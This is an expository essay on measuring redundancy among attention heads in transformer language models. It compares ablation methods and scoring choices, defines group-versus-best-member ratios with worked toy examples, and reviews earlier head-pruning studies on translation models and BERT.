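# Redundancy among attention heads: comparing a group's effect with that of its best single member

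## Attention heads, ablation and circuits

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer language model that move information from one position in a text to another. A small model has over a hundred and a large one has thousands. Redundancy among attention heads means that several heads can carry the same behaviour, so the model keeps it after losing one of them. This matters in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained model's internals to work out how it produces its outputs, because the field's usual test removes heads one at a time. The test works well on heads that nothing else can replace but can miss a head that has a substitute, so researchers who rely on it may get an incomplete account of the model.

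### From tokens to logits

A transformer reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then keeps a running vector for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream after the last layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added.

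A head does its work in a few steps. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value for that position. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, by taking dot products. A function called softmax converts these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head uses the weights to average the values. If A<sub>ij</sub> is the weight that position i gives to position j, and v<sub>j</sub> is the value at j, the result is r<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> A<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>. A last matrix maps r<sub>i</sub> back to the size of the residual stream, and the head adds it there. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the compact form of everything before that last step:

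softmax(QKᵀ/√d<sub>k</sub>)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all positions, and d<sub>k</sub> is the dimension of a key vector. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it carries over.

Each attention head reads the residual stream, which contains the output of heads in earlier layers but not of other heads in the same layer. Removing one head can therefore change what a later head does, which causes much of the difficulty described below.

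Finally, the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Apart from the normalisation, which rescales the whole stream, the step from stream to logits is linear, so a head that adds a vector to the stream adds a definite amount to each logit.

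### Two tasks and a score

Much of the evidence on redundancy comes from two tasks simple enough that researchers know the right answer and roughly what the model has to do to reach it.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The model has to identify the name that occurs twice and output the other one. Wang and colleagues generated the prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random, so the answer depends on how the names are arranged and hardly at all on which names they are.

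They scored the model by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words, which the logit difference leaves out. A head that favours names in general raises both logits equally and doesn't change the score.

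The logit difference is also preferable because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, components add to logits, while their effect on probabilities depends on the logits the model already has. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. Accuracy is cruder still, because it doesn't change until the wrong answer overtakes the right one. But the logit difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the individual logits as well.

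The other task is induction on repeated random tokens. The prompt might be "fence seven purple river tax fence seven purple river", and the right continuation is "tax". Ordinary knowledge of English doesn't help, because the words are in random order. The model can only look back to the earlier "river" and repeat what followed. In general, given [A][B] … [A], the model should predict [B]. The same mechanism is useful in normal text, where "sat on the mat" is a likely continuation of "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

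Elhage and colleagues found heads that do this in models with two attention layers and named them induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) later defined them by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence of the current one, and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. It depends on a head in an earlier layer, which writes a record of the preceding token into each position. In the example, the position of "tax" then carries the information "preceded by river". At the second "river", the induction head attends to "tax" because of that record and copies the word.

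Researchers usually score the induction task by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, because a random sequence has no obvious wrong answer to compare with the right one. For example, Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, runs both tasks on the same six models and uses the logit difference for IOI and the loss for induction. Wang and colleagues found that two induction heads also contribute to IOI, by helping to signal that "John" has appeared before.

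### Ablation

Ablating a head means replacing its output with something that carries no information about the task, then running the rest of the model as usual. The head's effect is how far the score falls. No value in the model stands for a missing output, so researchers must choose a replacement. The common choices are zero, an average, or the head's output on a different text.

Zero ablation is the simplest kind of ablation, but it usually removes more than the experimenter wants. A head's output on an input x can be written as h(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is its average over many inputs and δ(x) is the part that varies. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates heads in reasoning models, uses this split to show that zero ablation deletes both parts, while mean ablation deletes only δ(x). Wang and colleagues suspected that later layers rely on μ as a fixed offset, and they found the results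 of zero ablation noisy.

The effect of mean ablation depends on which texts go into the average. Wang and colleagues used sentences from the same templates as the IOI sentences but with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". An average over these keeps the grammar and the expectation that a name comes next, but not the information that a name is repeated. An average over IOI sentences would have kept that information, which is half of what is needed to solve the task, because every IOI sentence contains some name twice.

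Resample ablation runs the model on a second text and copies the head's output from there, which in the notation above replaces μ + δ(x) with μ + δ(x′). Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it because the second text can differ from the first in just one respect. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in", the experiment picks out the heads that handle the landmark and passes over those that would behave the same for any English sentence about a place. The inserted output is also one that the model actually produces, whereas an average may not be. But it brings in new information, here about Paris, so a single replacement is weak evidence and researchers average the effects over many. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that this differs from mean ablation, which inserts the average output and measures its effect. The two methods can give different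 results because the computation after the head is not linear.

When an experiment removes only a few components, replacing their activations with zeros often gives similar results to replacing them with their means. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads most important for grade-school maths problems in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Performance fell by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with means, a gap well inside the variation between samples. Ablating five random heads lowered performance by about 6%, with an uncertainty nearly as large. GPT-2 looks like an exception. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) removed small sets of individual units, which are smaller than heads, and compared the damage from zeros with the damage from means. The two correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of the models, but at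 only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations often lie far from zero. This exception matters because much of the detailed work on heads uses GPT-2 small.

The choice of replacement matters far more when researchers keep a few components and replace all the others than when they remove only a few. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran both experiments on one model. For removal, the three replacements gave results within seven points of each other. With only the selected components in place, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with resampling. The higher figure is not evidence that the selected components strongly support the prediction, because zeroing everything else also removes whatever opposed the prediction, which can then survive with little support.

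Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, draw the stronger conclusion that the ablation partly defines the task. They give the example of a tiny hand-compiled transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each character. Position is the same in every text, so resampling leaves that connection intact and it appears to do nothing, while zeroing destroys it and it appears essential. Neither result is wrong, because zero ablation tests for everything the model needs in order to respond at all, while resampling tests for what it needs to tell one input from another. I think this fairly clearly means that a redundancy comparison needs to use the same replacement for a group of heads and for its individual members, or it will mix two kinds of test.

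### Circuits and the one-at-a-time test

Wang and colleagues treat a model as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and define a circuit as the part of the graph responsible for a given behaviour. Their IOI circuit has 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. They tested it by mean-ablating everything outside it, treating each head as part of the circuit only at the token positions where they thought it mattered, and found that the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues later got systematically lower figures with resampling, and figures well above 100% when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads.

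The search for a circuit nearly always starts with single heads, mainly because testing groups takes far more compute. In GPT-2 small, testing every head once takes 144 ablations, testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every set of five takes about 481 million. Pythia-6.9B, one of the larger models in Venkatesh's study, has 1,024 heads and more than half a million pairs. Each ablation means running the model on a batch of prompts, so Venkatesh scores single heads on 20 sentences each and uses the full set of 500 only for the follow-up.

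Single ablation also produces one number per head, which makes its results easy to use. A researcher can rank the heads and study what the top ones attend to. Heimersheim and Nanda call this the exploratory stage and distinguish it from the confirmatory stage, in which researchers alter many components at once to test a finished hypothesis. Wang and colleagues explored in a similar way, but their intervention changed only the direct route from a head to the logits or to another chosen component.

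### When either of two heads is enough

If two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, regardless of what the other does, the intact model scores 4. Removing either head lowers the score to 2, so ablating one head at a time detects both and measures their effects correctly. Two heads that do the same job are therefore not a problem for single ablation when the score is additive. They are a problem when the score is accuracy, because a logit difference of 2 still gives the right answer, and accuracy falls only when both heads are removed.

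Now suppose the second head sits in a later layer and adds nothing while the first is in place, but adds 4 when the first is missing. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 4, while removing both drops it to 0. The same pattern arises if both heads send the same signal to a later component that responds equally to one copy or two. In these cases, choosing a better score does not help, because the model's output itself is the same after each single removal.

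Heimersheim and Nanda describe this redundancy as an OR gate, where either input is enough. They note that the reverse experiment, copying a head's normal output into a run on an altered prompt, finds both inputs because either one restores the behaviour. But that experiment fails on an AND gate, where both inputs are necessary and restoring only one has no effect. Ablation works well on an AND gate. Neither method works for every arrangement, and a researcher who is still exploring a model doesn't know which arrangement it has.

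Checking the finished circuit may not expose the mistake either. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical parallel circuits joined by an OR. If a researcher has found only one of them and ablates everything else, the behaviour will survive in full, so the account will pass the test even though it omits half the mechanism. Kadem and Zheng raise the same difficulty for importance scores in general. If two components do the same job, each looks unimportant on its own, even though losing both does great damage.

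Real heads are rarely such perfect substitutes, and ablating a head that has a partial replacement usually still has an effect, though a smaller one. The replacements are harder to detect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether single ablation could pick out the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in GPT-2 small, which take over copying the name when the usual heads are removed. Single ablation ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

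## How to compare a group with its best member

A head that has a substitute can look unimportant when a researcher ablates it alone. The researcher can instead ablate the suspected substitutes together and compare that damage with the damage from ablating each one alone. For a group of n heads, this requires n + 1 ablations and one run of the intact model, so it takes little compute once there is a group to test. Interpreting the result is harder, because heads that each contribute part of an effect can give the same numbers as heads that compensate for each other's removal.

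### Three measures

Let f(S) be the model's score after ablating every head in the set S, and let f(∅) be the score of the intact model. The effect of S is the fall in the score:

e(S) = f(∅) − f(S)

A positive effect means damage. If the score is a loss, where higher is worse, the two terms change places. Write e<sub>i</sub> for the effect of ablating head i alone and e<sub>best</sub> for the largest of these single effects. Three measures compare the group with its members:

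- group excess = e(S) − e<sub>best</sub>
- group-to-best ratio: R = e(S) / e<sub>best</sub>
- joint-to-sum ratio: A = e(S) / (e<sub>1</sub> + e<sub>2</sub> + … + e<sub>n</sub>)

The excess has the same units as the score, such as logits, while R and A have no units. R is 1 when the best head alone has the same effect as the whole group. A is 1 when the single effects add up to the group effect. The group is superadditive when A is above 1 and subadditive when A is below 1.

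### Five models with two heads

Five imaginary models show how the measures behave. Each scores 8 when intact and 0 when both heads are removed, so the group effect is always 8. The models differ only in their scores when one head is removed.

| Model | e<sub>1</sub> | e<sub>2</sub> | e(S) | Group excess | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
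| Partial backup | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Full backup | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | undefined | undefined |
| Serial chain | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With one carrier, head 1 produces the whole effect and head 2 contributes nothing. With equal shares, each head adds 4 regardless of the other. In full backup, as in the earlier example, two heads send the same signal to a later component. In partial backup, that component loses an eighth of its response when one copy is missing. In the serial chain, head 2 depends on what head 1 writes, so losing either one destroys the behaviour. An induction head depends in the same way on the earlier head that records the preceding token.

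In the last four models, the heads are interchangeable in their effect on the score, and s, the score with one head left, determines everything else. Each single effect is 8 − s, R is 8/(8 − s), and A is half of R. The serial chain has s = 0, equal shares s = 4, partial backup s = 7 and full backup s = 8. As one head comes closer to being enough, both ratios grow without limit, and at s = 8 they are undefined because the denominator is zero. The excess stays finite, so it is the only one of the three measures that works for full backup.

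A more serious weakness of R is that it can be high even when no head compensates for the loss of another. If n heads each add the same amount c, the group effect is nc and the best single effect is c, so R = n, or 20 for a group of 20 heads. A high R therefore shows that no single head accounts for the damage, but it doesn't show whether the heads make separate contributions or can replace each other.

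Even at a realistic value such as 2, R can be the same for a pair of heads with equal shares and a pair in which one head backs up the other. Suppose head 1 normally produces the whole effect, and head 2 contributes nothing unless head 1 is removed, in which case it makes up half the loss. Removing head 1 alone has an effect of 4, removing head 2 alone has an effect of 0, and removing both has an effect of 8. R is 2, the same as for equal shares. The joint-to-sum ratio, A, is 2 instead of 1 because it compares the group effect with the sum of the single effects.

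The serial chain shows that R = 1 can also mislead. R = 1 suggests that only one head is important, but the chain has two, and both are indispensable. Single ablation finds both heads, and A = 0.5 shows that their effects overlap.

A can also mislead when a group has more than two heads. For example, a model might contain a full backup pair and a two-head serial chain whose contributions add. If the four single effects are 0, 0, 8 and 8, and the group effect is 16, then A is 1 and R is 2. Two heads with equal, additive effects would give the same values, because the backup pair's superadditivity cancels the chain's subadditivity. Measuring each pair separately would reveal this, but would miss interactions that need three or more heads.

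### How the two ratios constrain each other

Suppose that no single effect is negative, that at least one is positive, and that the group effect is positive. The sum of the single effects is then at least as large as the biggest of them, and at most n times as large:

e<sub>best</sub> ≤ e<sub>1</sub> + … + e<sub>n</sub> ≤ n e<sub>best</sub>

Dividing e(S) by each of the three terms reverses the order and gives

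A ≤ R ≤ nA

R = A × m, where m is the sum of the single effects divided by the largest. The value of m lies between 1 and n and measures how evenly the single effects are spread. R is at its lower limit, A, when only one head has a non-zero single effect, and at its upper limit, nA, when all the single effects are equal. Because R depends on both evenness (m) and interaction (A), it can't distinguish shared labour from backup.

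The inequality is useful when a paper reports only one of the ratios. If R is larger than n, the number of heads in the group, A must be above 1, so a reader can tell that the group is superadditive even if the paper doesn't report the other heads' single effects. If A is below 1/n, R must be below 1, so removing the whole group does less damage than removing its best member.

Neither conclusion is safe if some heads have negative effects, meaning that removing them raises the score. With single effects of 5 and −3 and a group effect of 4, R is 0.8 and A is 2. The sum in A's denominator is only 2 because the negative effect offsets most of the positive one. A researcher should list the single effects in such a case, since a high A may reflect only this cancellation.

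### Two meanings of "redundant"

Papers use "redundancy" for opposite results. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, redundancy among GPT-2 small's name-copying heads appears when the usual heads and their backups are removed together, which does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their single effects. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) in Google's Gemma-2-9B. It computes the same joint-to-sum ratio for pairs of heads but labels values above 1 "synergistic" and those below 1 "redundant". One pair with a ratio of 0.235 counts as strongly redundant.

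Both usages are sound, but they apply to different experiments. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives the general definition from cooperative game theory. If v is the worth of a set of players, the interaction effect between players i and j is v({i, j}) − v(i) − v(j), the value that cooperation adds. Suppose two heads send identical signals, either of which is enough for a score of 8. If worth means the score when the heads are present, each head is worth 8 alone and the pair is also worth 8, so the interaction is −8 and the pair is subadditive. If worth means the drop in score when the heads are removed, each head is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 8, so the interaction is +8 and the same pair is superadditive.

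So redundancy means subadditivity when an experiment measures contributions and superadditivity when it measures damage. *Gotta Catch them all* measures damage, so its label is misleading. Its "redundant" pairs look more like the serial chain than like backups, but the chain doesn't fit the example either. In the chain, removing both heads does the same damage as removing one. In the example, with two heads and A = 0.235, R can be at most 0.47, so removing both did less than half the damage of removing the more important one alone. One possible reason is that the score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move from their original values. If two ablations push the probabilities in opposite directions, doing both can leave them closer to where they started.

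### Restoring heads instead of removing them

The same reversal occurs when researchers restore heads' normal outputs in a run on an altered prompt and measure how much of the score returns. Restoring outputs identifies the inputs to an OR gate but misses those to an AND gate, while ablation does the opposite. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs both methods identify. In the table of two-head models, the equal-shares model is an ADDER gate, the full-backup model is an OR gate, and the serial chain is an AND gate.

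For a pair of heads the reversal is exact. Start with both heads ablated and restore head 1. The model is now in the same state as if only head 2 were missing, so the recovery is

r<sub>1</sub> = e(S) − e<sub>2</sub>

and likewise r<sub>2</sub> = e(S) − e<sub>1</sub>. Restoring both recovers e(S). The interaction in the restoring experiment is therefore

e(S) − r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub> = −[e(S) − e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>]

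which is the interaction in the ablation experiment with its sign changed. Applied to the five models, this gives:

| Model | Recovery from head 1, head 2, both | A when ablating | A when restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| One carrier | 8, 0, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 4, 4, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial backup | 7, 7, 8 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Full backup | 8, 8, 8 | undefined | 0.5 |
| Serial chain | 0, 0, 8 | 0.5 | undefined |

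The results of an experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model from Alibaba, are easy to misinterpret. The prompt names four fruits, counts off three of them and leaves the model to supply the missing one. The altered prompt swaps one of the counted fruits, which changes the answer. Restoring either head 4 or head 9 in layer 12 recovers 17.2% of the gap in logit difference between the two prompts. Restoring both recovers 74.8%, more than twice the sum of their separate effects. This means that the heads depend on each other, whereas the same pattern in an ablation experiment would suggest backup. With both heads restored, removing either one lowers the recovery to 17.2%, a loss of 57.6 points. Calculated from these losses, A is 74.8/(57.6 + 57.6), or 0.65.

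Yet ablating all 16 attention heads of layer 12 on the normal prompt left 92.6% of the model's usual logit difference. Each of the two heads depends on the other, but under normal conditions the model has other routes to the answer. On the altered prompt those routes carry the wrong answer, so they can't make up for a missing head. Although it is only an illustration from one pair of prompts, this result shows that the exact reversal holds only when the restoring experiment starts from a run missing only those two heads. A standard restoring experiment corrupts the whole prompt, which also disables substitutes outside the pair.

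With more than two heads, restoring one head may not reveal an effect that ablating one misses. Suppose the behaviour needs any two of three heads. Ablating one leaves two, so the behaviour remains. Restoring one to a run that lacks all three leaves only one, so the behaviour doesn't return. Each head therefore has an effect of zero in both experiments, even though ablating all three would eliminate the behaviour.

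### Choosing what to insert

The choice of replacement can determine which head comes out best. An experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B, for example, used as its score the activity of one feature that responds to repeated words. A feature here is a direction in the residual stream found by a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to split a model's internal vectors into simpler parts. Setting the output of head 3 in layer 12 to zero cut the feature's activity by 57%, compared with 19% for head 0 and 12% for head 6, so head 3 was clearly the best single head.

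Replacing head 3's output with its mean, rather than with zero, raised the feature's activity by 7%, and mean-ablating any single head in the layer changed it by at most about 14% in either direction. R would have had a large denominator under zero ablation but no usable one under mean ablation. The feature may depend on many heads that each contribute a little or on heads that compensate for each other, and single ablations can't distinguish these cases.

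Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, offer a principled way out. They distinguish two reasons why a replacement does damage. Deletion removes the information that the component carried, while spoofing inserts misleading information, for instance by making the model treat one input as if it were another. Importance should reflect only deletion. Their optimal ablation therefore replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

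a* = argmin<sub>a</sub> E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at the value a, and L measures the difference between the two predictions.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so they can at best equal it. Resampling draws its replacement at random, so its expected damage is an average over the damage from many fixed values, which can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. Since the optimal constant also contains no information about the particular input, any extra damage from these other methods is entirely spoofing.

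That extra damage is large. On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that the median component's effect under optimal ablation was 33.0% of its effect under mean ablation, 17.7% of its effect under resampling and 11.1% of its effect under zero ablation. They also compared each method's ranking of the components with that from a more targeted ablation, which swaps in outputs from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation, so zero ablation is the most likely to give a different best head.

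Optimal ablation is awkward for group comparisons, though, because the best constant for one head depends on which other heads are ablated. Each group therefore needs its own optimisation, which Li and Janson call intractable for search methods that test many candidate circuits. Reusing the constants from the single ablations would save work, but any error would overstate the group effect relative to the true optimum, raising both R and A. For a handful of groups, fitting new constants seems worthwhile. For a large search, targeted resampling or mean ablation is more practical.

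### Choosing the score

Accuracy distorts the ratios because it has a floor. Suppose a model always chooses correctly between two names, and ablating either of two heads lowers its accuracy to 60%. If ablating both leaves it guessing, accuracy falls to 50%. The single effects are 40 points each and the group effect is 50, so A is 0.63. The heads look subadditive even if their contributions to the logit difference add perfectly. The opposite error can occur when the intact model has a large margin, making two additive heads look like perfect backups.

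Logits don't have this floor, but a single logit can also mislead. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested groups of heads that tend to attend to the same inputs. In Pythia 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, Xu zeroed nine heads in the first four layers while the model read ordinary text. The average logit of the correct next token fell from 12.19 to 9.19, but the cross-entropy loss rose only from 5.96 to 6.01. Accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%.

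Xu concludes that the nine heads do important work and that later layers partly reconstruct it, so that the loss hardly changes. This may be true, but the figures allow a simpler explanation. Cross-entropy for one prediction is

loss = log Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(z<sub>k</sub>) − z<sub>target</sub>

where z<sub>k</sub> is the logit of token k. If the target logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. The logits of the competing tokens therefore fell by nearly as much as that of the right one. A fall common to all logits changes no probability, so most of the apparent collapse had no consequence for the model's predictions. The drop in accuracy suggests that the heads do matter, though much less than the logit implies.

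The same calculation applies to Xu's test on OLMo 1B, another open model of similar size. Removing ten heads lowered the target logit by 4.88 and raised the loss by 1.44, so about 3.4 of the 4.88 was a drop shared by the competing tokens. Xu recommends the target logit and accuracy as more reliable scores than the loss. That advice seems wrong for the target logit, at least when it is used alone. A logit difference cancels any common shift, so it is the better basis for R and A when the task has a clear wrong answer. Ordinary text has no clear wrong answer, but the loss also cancels a common shift and can be used there, though it can hide a drop in skill if the ablation also makes the model less overconfident.

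Damage can exceed 100% even with a good score. Venkatesh found that ablating one head in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B changed the IOI logit difference from 0.389 to −0.146, a fall of 137.5%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the fall was 175.3%. Both models began to prefer the wrong name. If ablating a larger group left such a model indifferent between the names, the group effect would be 100% and R would be below 1. Capping damage at 100% would hide this, so it is better to report the raw scores before and after ablation.

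### Noise, selection and small denominators

Each measured effect is an average over a limited number of prompts, so it has some error. Picking the largest of several measured effects tends to select a head whose error is positive. Suppose ten heads each have a true effect of 0.10, their contributions add, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 standard deviations, so the best single effect will measure about 0.25. The group effect is 1.0, so R will be about 4 instead of 10. This bias makes redundancy look smaller than it is, and it grows with the number of heads, since the largest of 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations.

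Xu found the same bias in a different calculation, which tested whether clusters of heads in a third model, OLMoE-1B-7B, matched known types of head. Agreement across the full set of examples was 0.006, where 0 is the level expected by chance. When he split the examples into four parts at random and kept the highest agreement from any part, it averaged 0.085 and reached 0.151, although the split contained no information about the heads.

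Small samples add random error to the upward bias from picking the highest score, as Venkatesh's 20-sentence scores show. The top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.77, but the separate check that produced the 137.5% figure implies an effect of 0.54. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures are 0.95 and 0.71. Both differences are consistent with this bias, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the initial score was too low, at 1.86 against 2.40. The highest score is inflated on average, and with so few sentences a single result can be too high or too low.

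Selecting the group on the test data biases the result in the opposite direction. A researcher who tries every pair of heads in GPT-2 small and keeps the one with the largest excess will select an error of nearly four standard deviations, if the errors are independent, even when no pair has any real excess. The usual solution is to choose the group on one set of prompts and measure it on another. This also works for the best single head, but the head chosen on the first set may not be the best, so its effect on the second set will on average be at or below the true maximum, while the largest effect measured on the test prompts is on average at or above it. Reporting both figures therefore brackets the true denominator of R, on average.

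R also becomes unstable as that denominator approaches zero, which happens when heads are good backups for each other. If the group effect is 8 and the best single effect is measured as 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, R is 80. If the true single effect were 0.2, R would be 40, and if it were 0.01, R would be 800. The excess stays between 7.8 and 7.99 in all three cases. A very high ratio mostly reflects a tiny denominator, so it is a poor way to rank models or circuits. Dividing the group effect by the upper end of the plausible range for the best single effect gives a more cautious figure. With an upper limit of 0.3, R is at least about 27, ignoring any error in the group effect itself.

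### Counting heads

Some papers count how many heads must be removed before the behaviour fails. Venkatesh reports "heads-to-80%", the number of greedy ablations needed to destroy 80% of the score. A greedy procedure first removes the head whose loss does the most damage, then repeats this with the remaining heads. A related count is the size of the smallest group whose removal destroys the behaviour. At the same threshold, this count can't exceed the greedy one.

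When heads back each other up, a greedy search can remove far more heads than the smallest destructive group contains. For example, if two of a model's 144 heads are full backups for each other and the rest are irrelevant, the smallest destructive group has two heads. But removing any single head has no effect, so a greedy search has no basis for choosing which to remove first. If it removes heads at random and measures the rest again after each step, it takes about 48 removals on average to reach one of the two, and the next measurement identifies the other. If it follows a fixed ranking without measuring again, it needs about 97 removals on average to remove both. A high greedy count may therefore mean that the behaviour is distributed across many heads, or that it depends on a tiny circuit the search couldn't detect.

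*Rethinking Circuit Completeness* shows that the smallest complete circuit includes all inputs of every OR and ADDER gate but only one input of every AND gate. These are also the inputs that must be removed to eliminate a gate's output. In the two-head models, the smallest destructive group therefore has one head for one carrier and for the serial chain, and two for equal shares and for full backup. Like R, the size of this group doesn't distinguish heads that share a job from heads that can each do all of it.

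Another measure compares the group with single heads input by input. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026), which studies models that take both images and text, looks at the inputs where ablating a group changes the model's answer and reports the share where no single-head ablation changes it. This measure is easy to understand, but a high share doesn't prove that the heads back each other up, because it can also occur when their contributions simply add. For example, if the right answer leads by 3 logits and ten heads each contribute 1 logit to that lead, removing any one head leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all ten reverses it.

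### Matched random groups

Removing many heads at once harms a model even if they have nothing to do with the task, so a group's effect should be compared with that of random groups of the same size. Xu draws five random groups for each test and divides the difference between the chosen group's effect and their average by the standard deviation of the random results. For one group of 25 heads across seven layers of Pythia 1B, the random heads came from the same layers. Removing the chosen group raised the loss on repeated random tokens by 2.69. Removing the random groups raised it by 1.47 on average, so more than half of the increase would be expected from removing 25 random heads from those layers.

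Five random groups are too few for strong claims. If the chosen group were no different from the others, it would still have a one in six chance of being the most damaging of the six. Reducing that chance to one in 20 takes 19 random groups. The standard deviation of five results is also unreliable, and dividing by it can produce large numbers from modest effects. In OLMo 1B, a loss increase of 1.44 on ordinary text was 36 standard deviations because the five random groups happened to give nearly identical results. A larger increase of 1.85 on repeated tokens was only 1.8 standard deviations.

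Removing a larger group of heads does not always do more damage, so the effect of removing a whole layer is not a safe upper limit on the effect of removing some of its heads. In the repeated-token test on OLMo 1B, removing five heads from the first layer raised the loss by 1.85, while removing all 16 raised it by 1.78. However, the intact model got only 1% of these predictions right, so there was little behaviour to destroy.

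*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses a stricter match. It drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 closest to the real set in damage to the task, overall change in the model's output and layer depth. It then ran the comparison on new prompts. Random groups matched only in size can show that the chosen heads matter more than others. For claims about backup, it is more relevant to compare with groups that also do the same damage, because this can show whether a result depends on which heads are missing or only on how badly the model is impaired.

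### A short protocol

1. Choose the score and the replacement before testing any group, and use both throughout. A logit difference is the best score if the task has a clear wrong answer. The replacement should come from similar prompts that lack only the information under study.
2. Choose the group on one set of prompts and measure it on another. Ablate each member alone, then all of them together, on the same prompts.
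3. Report the intact score, every single effect and the group effect, with their uncertainties. Negative single effects and damage above 100% should stay visible.
4. Calculate the group excess, R and A. If the best single effect is not clearly above zero, give the excess and a lower limit for R instead of the ratio itself.
5. In groups of three or more, test the pairs as well. Where A suggests backup, ablate the apparent primary heads first and check whether the effects of the others grow.
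6. Repeat the ablation on at least 19 random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Compare their group effects and excesses with those of the chosen group, but not their values of R, because the single effects of random heads are often close to zero.
7. Repeat the main comparison with a second replacement. If a different head becomes the best one, report both versions.

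## Removing heads from translation models and BERT

The question of redundancy among heads goes back to 2019, when two groups of researchers removed heads from trained translation models and found that most of the heads seemed unnecessary. Those models are now obsolete, and the researchers were more interested in how many heads a model needs, which affects its size and speed, than in which heads produce a given behaviour. Later papers still cite the results as evidence that attention heads are redundant, though they support that claim less directly than the citations suggest.

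### One head at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, tested two models. The first translates English into French. Its encoder reads the English sentence and its decoder writes the French one, with attention within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Each of these three kinds of attention has six layers of 16 heads, or 96 heads, for a total of 288. The second model was BERT, a 2018 Google model with 144 heads, fine-tuned to judge how two sentences relate logically. Michel and colleagues set heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy for BERT and BLEU for the translation model. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

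The intact translation model scored 36.05. Removing one encoder head at a time changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those changes were improvements. The largest fall was 0.53 and the largest rise was 0.24. The threshold for significance was 1%, so about one of the eight could be due to chance. The effects of removing single heads correlated at above 0.5 with the effects on a second set of texts of a different kind, so they weren't only noise. Michel and colleagues concluded that "most heads are redundant given the rest of the model".

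### Dispensable or redundant

That conclusion conflates two kinds of head. A head is dispensable if the model performs as well without it. It may be redundant, meaning that other components can substitute for it, or it may contribute nothing to the task. Removing the head alone has zero effect in either case.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to remove the head together with any components that might compensate for its loss. Damage greater than the sum of the individual effects is evidence of compensation. But a group effect of zero shows only that the model can do without the whole group, because another head or an MLP outside the group may be compensating.

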